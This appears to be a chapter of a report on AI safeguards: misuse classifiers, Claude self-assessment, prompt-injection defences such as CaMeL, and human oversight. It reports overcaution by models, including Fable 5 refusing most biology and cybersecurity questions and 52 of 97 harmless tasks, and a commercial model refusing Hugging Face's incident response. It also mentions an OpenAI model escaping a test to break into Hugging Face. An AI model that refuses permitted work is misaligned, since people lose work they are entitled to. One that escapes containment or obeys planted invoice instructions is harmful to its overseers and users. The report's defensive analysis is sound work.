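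Determined testers still get past checks of this kind. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that one monitor for AI agents missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. A provider that publishes a single miss rate should therefore also describe the attacks it used.

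### Asking the model about its own conversation

All the classifiers in the table screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but providers also have to find fraud, child abuse material and kinds of misuse that nobody has written rules for. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader check that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

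Screening a conversation using the model's own intermediate results takes little extra computation because those results are still in memory, whereas a separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at less than 2 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, a language model given detailed instructions. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones.

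The 78 per cent measures self-assessment's agreement with a stronger classifier, so harmful conversations that both missed don't lower it. If the classifier finds 80 per cent of all harmful conversations and self-assessment catches 78 per cent of those, self-assessment has caught 62 per cent of the total. It may also have caught any share of the 20 per cent the classifier missed, so the true figure could be anywhere from 62 to 82 per cent.

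The method should improve as models do, since the model that holds the conversation also assesses it. According to 凤凰网, the smallest of four models caught about 16 per cent of harmful conversations and the largest caught 96 per cent. A version trained without any examples of fraud still caught more than 80 per cent of the fraud in the test. If those figures are right, self-assessment handles unfamiliar kinds of misuse better than a classifier limited to a fixed list.

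O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment gains context but gives up independence, the usual weakness of a model that guards itself. Anthropic's tests give this objection some support. 凤凰网 reports that when the researchers used self-assessment to block requests as they arrived, the success rate of attacks fell only from 79 to 54 per cent. However, it gives a different explanation, which is that blocking shows attackers which message caused the problem, so they can keep changing it until it passes.

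Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where users can't see the flags. Each night the system groups the day's flags by organisation and sends the worst cases to the safety team. One customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. But the safety team sees cases only after the harmful answers have gone out. Self-assessment is useful against a fraud that runs for months but not against somebody who needs only one harmful answer, so it can't replace the classifiers that block such answers.

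### When harmful conversations are rare

A false alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but almost all conversations are harmless. Suppose one in 1,000 is harmful, and treat the 78 per cent for the moment as a true detection rate. Out of 100,000 conversations:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 78 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,077 |

Only 78 of the 1,077 flags are correct, or about 7 per cent. In general, with detection rate d, false alarm rate f and a share p of harmful conversations:

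share of flags that are correct = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Catching more of the harmful conversations barely increases the share of flags that are correct. Even if the check caught all 100, only 9 per cent of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at the original detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to less than 0.08 per cent.

A provider that banned every flagged user would ban about 13 innocent people for each guilty one. A flag of this quality can justify little more than a closer look by a better classifier or a person.

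An account's history is much better evidence of misuse than a single flag. Suppose each account has 20 conversations, and one account in 1,000 belongs to an abuser whose conversations are all harmful, so the share of harmful conversations is the same as before. Suppose also that the provider reviews only accounts with at least three flags. About one ordinary account in 1,000 would reach three flags by chance, so among 100,000 accounts the provider would review about 100 innocent ones and nearly all of the 100 abusers. About half of the reviewed accounts would belong to abusers, whereas only 7 per cent of single flags point to real misuse.

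That calculation assumes, too optimistically, that false alarms fall on users at random. A microbiologist asks about dangerous bacteria every day, and most of those questions may trigger the same false alarm. Reviewing users' histories therefore filters out random false alarms but still flags people whose work repeatedly triggers them. It also misses an abuser who sends one harmful request from each of 20 accounts, unless the provider can connect the accounts.

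### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

Some businesses buy access on zero-data-retention terms, which means the provider deletes requests and responses once it has processed them. The provider can still screen each request but can't connect it with earlier ones, so it can't review a customer's history.

With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after that, unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Many banks, hospitals and law firms couldn't easily accept this, because strict rules govern who may see their clients' information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that the company designed with more than 100 of them. It opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026, and works in four steps:

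1. The customer's conversations go into its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys.
2. Automated systems analyse a moving window of this traffic for patterns such as attempts to develop biological weapons, or signs that someone is using stolen login details.
3. If they find one, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, notes that it contains no requests or responses.
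4. The security team reads the conversations in question and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

No Anthropic employee can read the conversations. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring.

Having the customer examine the flags works well when, for example, a bank's employee misuses the model or someone uses a stolen password, because the bank wants to know and can investigate better than Anthropic could. It would work badly if the customer itself were the abuser, because the abuser's own staff would then examine the flags. Restricting the system to eligible customers reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

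OpenAI has developed a similar system called Private Safety Processing. Its existing checks for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction alone, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. In the new system, OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI then learns of a possible problem even if the customer would rather not report it, but the signal alone may not show whether the alarm was false.

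### Vetted users

A researcher who wants to repair a flaw in a bank's software and a thief who wants to exploit it may send identical requests. When they do, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone, so the provider needs information about who is asking.

Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, and its safeguards block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, but only a small number of trusted partners can use it. If the vetting works, the partners avoid false alarms and the provider can keep a strict threshold for everyone else. But vetting takes time, and anyone who steals a partner's login gets the model without those safeguards.

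Companies also need to control unfiltered access among their own workers and contractors. Anthropic introduced classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access. Outside vendors vetted these contractors, and Anthropic said that many of the vendors lacked adequate screening. Tests of the classifiers could not have revealed this gap, because the classifiers may have worked perfectly on all the traffic they received.

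### The cost of over-blocking

People who defend computer systems complain that safeguards hinder their work. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for the security company Cisco Talos, describes what happened after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual commercial model, which refused the request. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, but the change delayed its response. Bianco points out that most organisations don't have the expertise to switch models during an attack.

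Bianco also argues that screening burdens defenders more than attackers. Attackers can use downloadable models with few restrictions, and these have closed most of the gap with commercial models in reasoning ability. Defenders who rely on commercial models lose time to refusals and get less of an advantage in return.

Independent tests show that over-blocking can be severe in particular fields. When Fable 5's safeguards stop a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8 per cent of the tasks in one broad set of tests, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Neither figure can be compared with the 0.05 per cent refusal rate of the earlier classifiers, which covered fewer subjects and ran on ordinary traffic.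 A product can refuse very little ordinary traffic on average and still be almost useless to biologists.

Anthropic accepts part of the complaint. At first, it did not tell users when some of Fable 5's safeguards acted. In a June 2026 apology, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company called this "the wrong tradeoff". Hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause few false alarms because they are harder to work around, so the company expected visible ones to cause more until it had improved the classifiers. It promised to make the classifiers less sensitive to harmless requests and gave users a way to appeal. For the next model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable. The company reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch but acknowledges that the classifiers still block some harmless work.

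Anthropic's misuse report offers limited evidence that the strict safeguards keep attackers away. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, all the reported cases involved less capable Claude models. But Fable 5 was available for only part of the period, and the report includes only misuse that Anthropic detected.

Bianco's argument is strongest where downloadable models are as good as commercial ones, because blocking a request then barely hinders an attacker. But defenders can also switch to downloadable models, as Hugging Face did, and mainly lose the time it takes to switch. Where the commercial model is much better, a filter denies attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere, but defenders without vetted access lose them too. Bianco advises security teams to have a substitute ready and to measure how often their model refuses, which they can do by running requests from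 past incidents through it before they need the answers.

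## Protecting AI agents from hostile content

Screening users doesn't stop attacks that reach an AI system through the material it reads. For example, an honest clerk may ask an agent to pay today's invoices, but anyone who knows the company's e-mail address can send one. If an invoice contains a prompt injection, such as an instruction to forward the supplier list to a stranger, the agent may follow it.

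Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but nobody has found a reliable way to make a language model keep instructions and data apart. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, add that models may judge a text's authority by its wording rather than its source. If they do, a sentence in an invoice that is worded like an order from the company can pass for one.

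A prompt injection may only make a chatbot give a misleading answer, but it can make an agent send a payment or leak data. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker expose sensitive data by sending an e-mail, without the user clicking on anything. According to Anthropic, agents that browse the web are especially exposed because any page or advertisement may contain malicious instructions and the agent can click, download and fill in forms.

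### Detecting planted instructions

An injection detector is a safeguard classifier that looks for planted instructions in content before the agent acts on it. This is difficult mainly because ordinary business text is full of instructions. A supplier could normally write "Please disregard our previous invoice and pay this one", but a detector that reacts to words like "disregard" will flag it.

Akinrele and Gowda tested how much a detector's performance depends on where it is used. They trained several detectors on 694 prompts, 504 of them adversarial. The simplest used the frequency of words and word pairs. Another was DeBERTa, a small language model, and a third combined a similar model, RoBERTa, with hand-written rules. They also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner, without retraining it. The table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts each detector caught at a false alarm rate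 of 5 per cent.

| Test prompts | Word frequencies | DeBERTa | RoBERTa with rules | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same sources as the training data | 62 | 94 | 96 | 27 |
| Harmful requests mixed with ordinary ones | 28 | 52 | 59 | 21 |
| Injections mixed with harmless prompts that look suspicious | 54 | 60 | 44 | 0.3 |
| A standard collection of injections | 15 | 29 | 31 | 33 |

DeBERTa caught 94 per cent of attacks in the first test and 29 per cent in the last. LLM Guard did best on the standard collection but caught almost nothing when the harmless prompts contained suspicious words. With a stricter limit of 1 per cent false alarms, DeBERTa caught only about 10 per cent of the standard injections.

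DeBERTa's 60 per cent in the third test is also unreliable. It is the average of three versions trained on different samples of the same data, and their results had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. A company that trained its own version might get a much better or much worse detector.

The study is weak evidence about invoices in particular, because the training set was small and much of the material consisted of harmful user requests, which are a different problem from instructions hidden in a document. The results are also too favourable in one respect, because the researchers used the correct answers to set a separate threshold for 5 per cent false alarms on each test. A company has to choose its threshold beforehand, so both its false alarm rate and its miss rate would vary between settings.

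Many published detectors have proved ineffective in tests where attackers adjust to them, as Akinrele and Gowda note. Willison considers even a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks a failure as a security measure. That is too harsh for tasks where a missed attack does little harm, and a detector can also warn the company that somebody is attacking it. But having a detector is a poor reason to let an agent pay invoices unsupervised.

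### Limiting what an instruction can achieve

Containment means assuming that some planted instructions will get through and limiting the damage they can do. The simplest measure is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. The invoice agent has to read invoices and purchase orders and propose payments. It doesn't have to send e-mail, and without that permission it can't forward the supplier list, whatever instructions it reads.

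Isolation keeps hostile content away from other work. Willison describes a pattern called map-reduce, in which a separate agent examines each file and returns only a yes or no. The company could likewise use a fresh copy of the model for every invoice and accept only a supplier name, an invoice number, a date and an amount from each copy. An instruction in one invoice then can't affect how the system reads the next.

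The company can also list permitted destinations, such as the accounts the agent may pay and the websites it may open. The list works even if an attacker completely controls the agent's decisions, provided the agent can't edit it. The agent can't pay a new supplier until somebody adds the supplier's account to the list.

The agent can ask a person to confirm consequential actions. This works best when requests are rare, since people who receive them constantly tend to approve them without reading.

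### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines isolation with rules about where data may go. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, which uses two language models. The privileged model plans the work and never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools, so it can't send anything or make payments.

Suppose a clerk writes, "Pay the invoice that Miller sent this morning." CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

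1. The planner turns the request into a short program, using only the clerk's words and a description of the available tools. It has not received the invoice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the invoice.
3. The reader extracts the account number and the amount in a fixed format. The interpreter stores both without passing them to the planner.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Values inherit the tags of whatever they came from, so the account number carries a tag for Miller's e-mail.
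5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter applies the company's rules, which allow or deny the action according to the tool, the values and their tags.

The program might look like this:

```
invoice = get_latest_invoice("Miller")
details = reader("Find the account number and amount", invoice)
send_payment(details.account, details.amount)
```

If an invoice contains an instruction to forward the supplier list, the instruction has no effect, because the program processing the invoice has no line that sends e-mail and nothing in the invoice can add one. Security researchers call this protection control-flow integrity. It doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it works against instructions that nobody has seen before.

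The fifth step is necessary because the program can still use a bad value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule that forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Somebody has to write and update such rules, which CaMeL's developers acknowledge is a burden.

Untrusted content can also influence which planned steps the program takes. If the program pays overdue invoices at once and leaves the rest until Friday, a false due date will bring a payment forward. Tags can miss this influence. Suppose Miller has two accounts in the supplier register, and the program chooses between them according to the invoice. Both account numbers come from a trusted source, so the chosen one may carry a trusted tag even though the invoice determined the choice. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of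 such designs, finds that tags that follow data but not choices are not enough for some programs.

### What the protection costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tasks agents completed with and without CaMeL. The tasks were office jobs involving e-mail, banking, messaging and travel, and a coordinating agent assigned them to specialised agents. The researchers switched off CaMeL's rules about data, so the results show only the effect of separating planning from reading. Each model attempted 97 tasks without an attack and 949 with one.

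| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

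CaMeL halved the number of tasks GPT-4.1 completed but reduced GPT-5.5's total by only about a sixth. Fable 5's low score was partly due to its refusal of 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the other 45, CaMeL reduced its score from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent. However, CaMeL can still substantially reduce a stronger model's score. On a second set of tasks, about industrial equipment, Fable 5 fell from 88.4 to 67.0 per cent, while GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5 to 82.1.

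Most of the losses occur because the planner has to write its plan before the data has been read. If Miller's invoice refers to an attached price list, an ordinary agent can open the attachment, but a CaMeL program can do so only if the planner allowed for one. If the clerk writes "do what Miller asks in this e-mail", the planner cannot plan the steps, because they are in the untrusted text.

The table also makes it less clear that CaMeL is worth using. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, so in this test CaMeL would have reduced the share of work completed by 13 percentage points with no measurable gain in security. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from this result that GPT-5.5 is immune. They point to a public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which adaptive attackers had some success against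 every leading model tested. The argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee holds even for attacks that nobody thought to include in a test. This guarantee matters a good deal for an agent that makes payments but little for one that sorts newsletters.

*SecureClaw* (2026) presents a design that gives up some of the guarantee to complete more tasks. Its agent can still choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. It completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 29 for CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while SecureClaw's attack success rate was low. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's software for the comparison, so CaMeL might do better if its own developers adapted it.

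Other researchers have tried to reduce wasted work while keeping the plan fixed. CaMeL applies its rules as the program runs, so if the last step breaks a rule, all the earlier work is wasted. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before it runs. It works out the possible paths through the program and tests each one against the rules. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the planner for correction. Checking whole paths also allows rules about order, such as requiring an approval before every payment. To keep the check manageable, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

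Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, extended the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare in advance for every cookie banner and failed click. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's earlier office tasks. The agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Because a click has no fixed meaning, the company can't write a rule about clicks as it can about payments. Foerster and colleagues showed that a deceptive page could still get the agent to follow a harmful branch of its own plan.

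### Gaps between agents

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of them. Suppose one agent reads invoices and another makes payments, both under CaMeL. The first treats the text of an invoice as untrusted. But when it includes that text in a request to the second, the second treats the whole request as coming from its user. In a demonstration of this problem by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a system of three CaMeL agents that had to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker also sent it to an outside address. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the table above exploited this gap.

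One remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction channel. With this in place, no attack succeeded against any of the five models. The change lowered scores by an average of 3.2 percentage points in the equipment tasks, but GPT-5.5 dropped from 73.2 to 66.0 per cent in the office tasks.

CaMeL may protect agents much less if a company installs only its rules on commands. *INFUSE* (2026) tested such a version, without the isolated reader or the interpreter, on agents that run commands on a computer. It also tested Progent, a system that restricts an agent's permissions. In nine of ten comparisons, attacks were not clearly less successful than against an unprotected agent. Progent also reduced completed tasks by 64 to 75 per cent on three of four models. These results are not evidence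 against the full CaMeL design.

### How well current models resist on their own

Developers also train their models to ignore planted instructions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 resists them better than Opus 4.8 did when coding, browsing and using a computer. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8.

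Zero failures in 129 scenarios is a good result, but a model that failed in 2 per cent of such scenarios would still pass all 129 about 7 per cent of the time. The result also depends on the attacker. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but it may not include techniques that nobody has published.

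OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it trained by rewarding successful attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results from August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, and on 3.77 per cent of attacks hidden in content that the model read. The invoice company should use the second figure, because its clerks are honest but its invoices may contain hidden instructions. OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

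Anthropic's 2.0 per cent and OpenAI's 3.77 per cent can't be compared. Anthropic gave attackers 15 attempts, while OpenAI's figure is an average over single attacks, and the two companies used different attacks in different settings. The setting alone can change the result greatly. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without extra safeguards and in 57.1 per cent with them.

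These rates are low enough to make injection a rare problem for many users, but not for those whose agents handle payments. If the invoice company received three hostile invoices a month and each had a 3.77 per cent chance of success, it would suffer about one successful attack every nine months. The real rate could be lower or higher, because fraudsters may be less skilled than OpenAI's automated attacker or more persistent.

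### Forged bank details

The fraudster who poses as Miller and announces a new bank account doesn't have to plant an instruction. The message "We have changed banks, and our new details are below" is a false statement addressed to the accounts department. The table compares it with other hostile messages.

| Message | Injection detector | Separating planner and reader | Comparison with the company's records |
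|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice with a hidden instruction to forward the supplier list | May catch it | Stops it | Does not apply |
| Invoice with a hidden instruction to report a different account number | May catch it | Does not stop it | The supplier register reveals the wrong account |
| Notice of new bank details, with no hidden instruction | Has nothing to find | Does not stop it | The supplier register reveals the change |
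| Inflated invoice with the correct account | Has nothing to find | Does not stop it | The purchase order reveals the wrong amount |

A detector can't tell whether the third message is forged, because real suppliers send the same one when they change banks. If the company trained the detector to flag all such notices, it would have a useful list of account changes but still wouldn't know which ones were forged.

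Separating the two models doesn't help either. The reader correctly extracts the new account number, and the program pays that account as planned. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, an injection against a system with two models can't add an action, but it can produce a wrong answer that the plan then uses. In this case, the plan uses a wrong answer even though there was no injection.

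CaMeL's tags do help, because they show that the account number came from an e-mail. But if the company forbids payments to any account number from an untrusted source, and the program takes every account number from the invoice, it will pay nobody. The program needs a trusted source for the number. Willison describes the equivalent for e-mail, where the system can write to a known address without asking but needs the user's approval for an unknown one. The invoice program should therefore look up Miller's account in the supplier register and use the number on the invoice only for comparison:

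```
invoice = get_latest_invoice("Miller")
details = reader("Find the account number and amount", invoice)
account = look_up_account("Miller")
if details.account == account:
    send_payment(account, details.amount)
else:
    hold_for_clerk(invoice)
```

The amount still comes from the invoice, so it needs its own check against the purchase order. A rule can then allow the payment if the account comes from the register and the amount matches the order. Neither check requires anyone to decide whether the invoice looks suspicious.

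This check, like every check that relies on the register, fails if an agent reads the notice and updates Miller's entry. The invoice agent and any other agent that handles incoming mail should therefore have permission to read the register but not to change it.

Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the company also needs a safe way to update the register. A clerk can call Miller on the number already on file, because a number given in the message may be the fraudster's. If 40 suppliers change accounts in a year and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take less than seven hours in total. A new supplier has no number on file, so somebody has to find one in an independent source, such as a public company registry, before the first payment.

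## People as reviewers and approvers

The call to Miller about a new bank account works because the clerk has ten minutes, a phone number from the company's own records and the authority to hold the payment. A clerk who had five seconds and could see only the e-mail would add very little protection.

### Three forms of human oversight

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for three forms of oversight. A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets the system's aims and reviews its overall results.

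| Form | In the invoice system | Time needed | Information needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A clerk approves every payment | Enough to examine each case while the payment waits | The proposed payment and the records behind it | To refuse |
| On the loop | A clerk watches payments go out | Enough to act before the harm is final | A live view that makes unusual payments stand out | To stop the system without asking first |
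| Over the loop | An accountant examines a sample each month | Days or weeks | Complete records, including what happened later | To change the system and recover money |

If the company has half an hour to withdraw a payment order, a clerk on the loop must notice and stop a bad payment in that time. The accountant has far more time but sees far fewer cases. If 135 of 9,000 automatic payments are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about three of them. That gives a rough idea of the error rate but misses the other 132 or so errors.

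### Reviewers as a queue

Suppose 20 people answer requests from an AI system and take 30 seconds over each, so together they clear 40 a minute. On an ordinary day 30 requests arrive each minute and hardly any of them wait. Then something unusual happens and 60 arrive each minute:

backlog = (arrivals per minute − requests cleared per minute) × minutes

wait = backlog / requests cleared per minute

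After an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting and the newest will wait half an hour. If arrivals then fall back to 30 a minute, the team reduces the backlog by only ten a minute and needs another two hours to clear it. Unusual requests may also take longer to answer. If each takes 45 seconds, the team clears about 27 a minute, fewer than the 30 that arrive on an ordinary day.

A manager who staffs for average demand assumes that requests arrive independently, but an unusual event can cause many requests at once. The invoice company might normally telephone 40 suppliers a year about new bank accounts. If a bank closes and 600 suppliers change accounts in the same week, the calls will take 100 hours. Fraudsters may well send fake notices that week, when the clerks have the least time to check them.

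### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

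Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began recalling cars to their depots because some of its own buildings had lost power.

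At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and the agents' answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and worked faster to park the cars or bring them back. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

In those 11 hours, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The regulator's definition covers stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help, though Waymo says it can't always tell whether the help was necessary. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the other cars, at most 63, some of which were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knows of two cars that police, firefighters or other first responders had to move.

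Waymo says some of these stops may have been due to congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or ordinary delays such as a crowded merge, rather than dark signals. It does not say how many were at dark signals or how long the stops lasted, although the regulator had asked about duration. Without the durations, the 96 per cent is only partly reassuring, because a stop counts as resolved even if the car blocks a junction for 20 minutes before driving on.

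Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so they could usually handle them, but there were too few people to answer the cars' requests. Speculating about the cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith adds that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can compound delays beyond what the shortage alone would cause. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first. Waymo has since confirmed a backlog, but not that its agents answered requests in a bad order.

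Waymo now alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The second change is probably more useful because it stops the queue from forming. Both are specific to dark signals, so an earthquake that led cars to send other kinds of requests could overload the agents again.

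### Remote staffing and the Senate inquiry

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that it has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. Waymo says this is normally enough because cars resolve most of their requests before an agent replies, and the average answer takes "a matter of seconds". But if all 829 cars had requested help at once, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, 70 agents with no other work would have needed about six minutes to reply to them all.

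Waymo also says it can move work between its four sites and bring in more agents "when needed". It doesn't say how many or how quickly.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks must remain safe if no remote specialist answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars are meant to find a place to pull over if they lose their connection. According to Waymo, the agents could be reached during the blackout but were overloaded, and some cars waited where they were.

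Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and all seven refused to say how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Outsiders therefore can't estimate the queue at Waymo, because they know how many agents it has but not how many requests arrive. The senator's staff also criticised transmission delays, which ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, but these would have made little difference in the blackout, when cars stood still for minutes.

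A remote agent's quick answer can also be wrong. All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the computer didn't flag.

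*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
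|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. A real product with so many errors would probably lose its users' trust, so the drop in everyday practice may be smaller.

Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received the original recommendations and scored 84.9 per cent on average. The others received recommendations with errors planted in three of the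 six cases and scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points on average.

Other experiments have found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimate before receiving AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one, and in 29 the advice corrected their mistake. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it made the errors larger. The 7 per cent can't be compared directly with the mammogram results, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right.

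*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people from the US Military Academy and the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. If a company trains its clerks to distrust the AI system, they could therefore accept less incorrect advice but reject more correct advice.

In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* found that as a simulated model became more accurate, people did better overall but were more likely to accept its false detections. Reviewers of a more accurate model may therefore miss a larger share of its errors, even though it makes fewer of them.

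### Looking for rare faults

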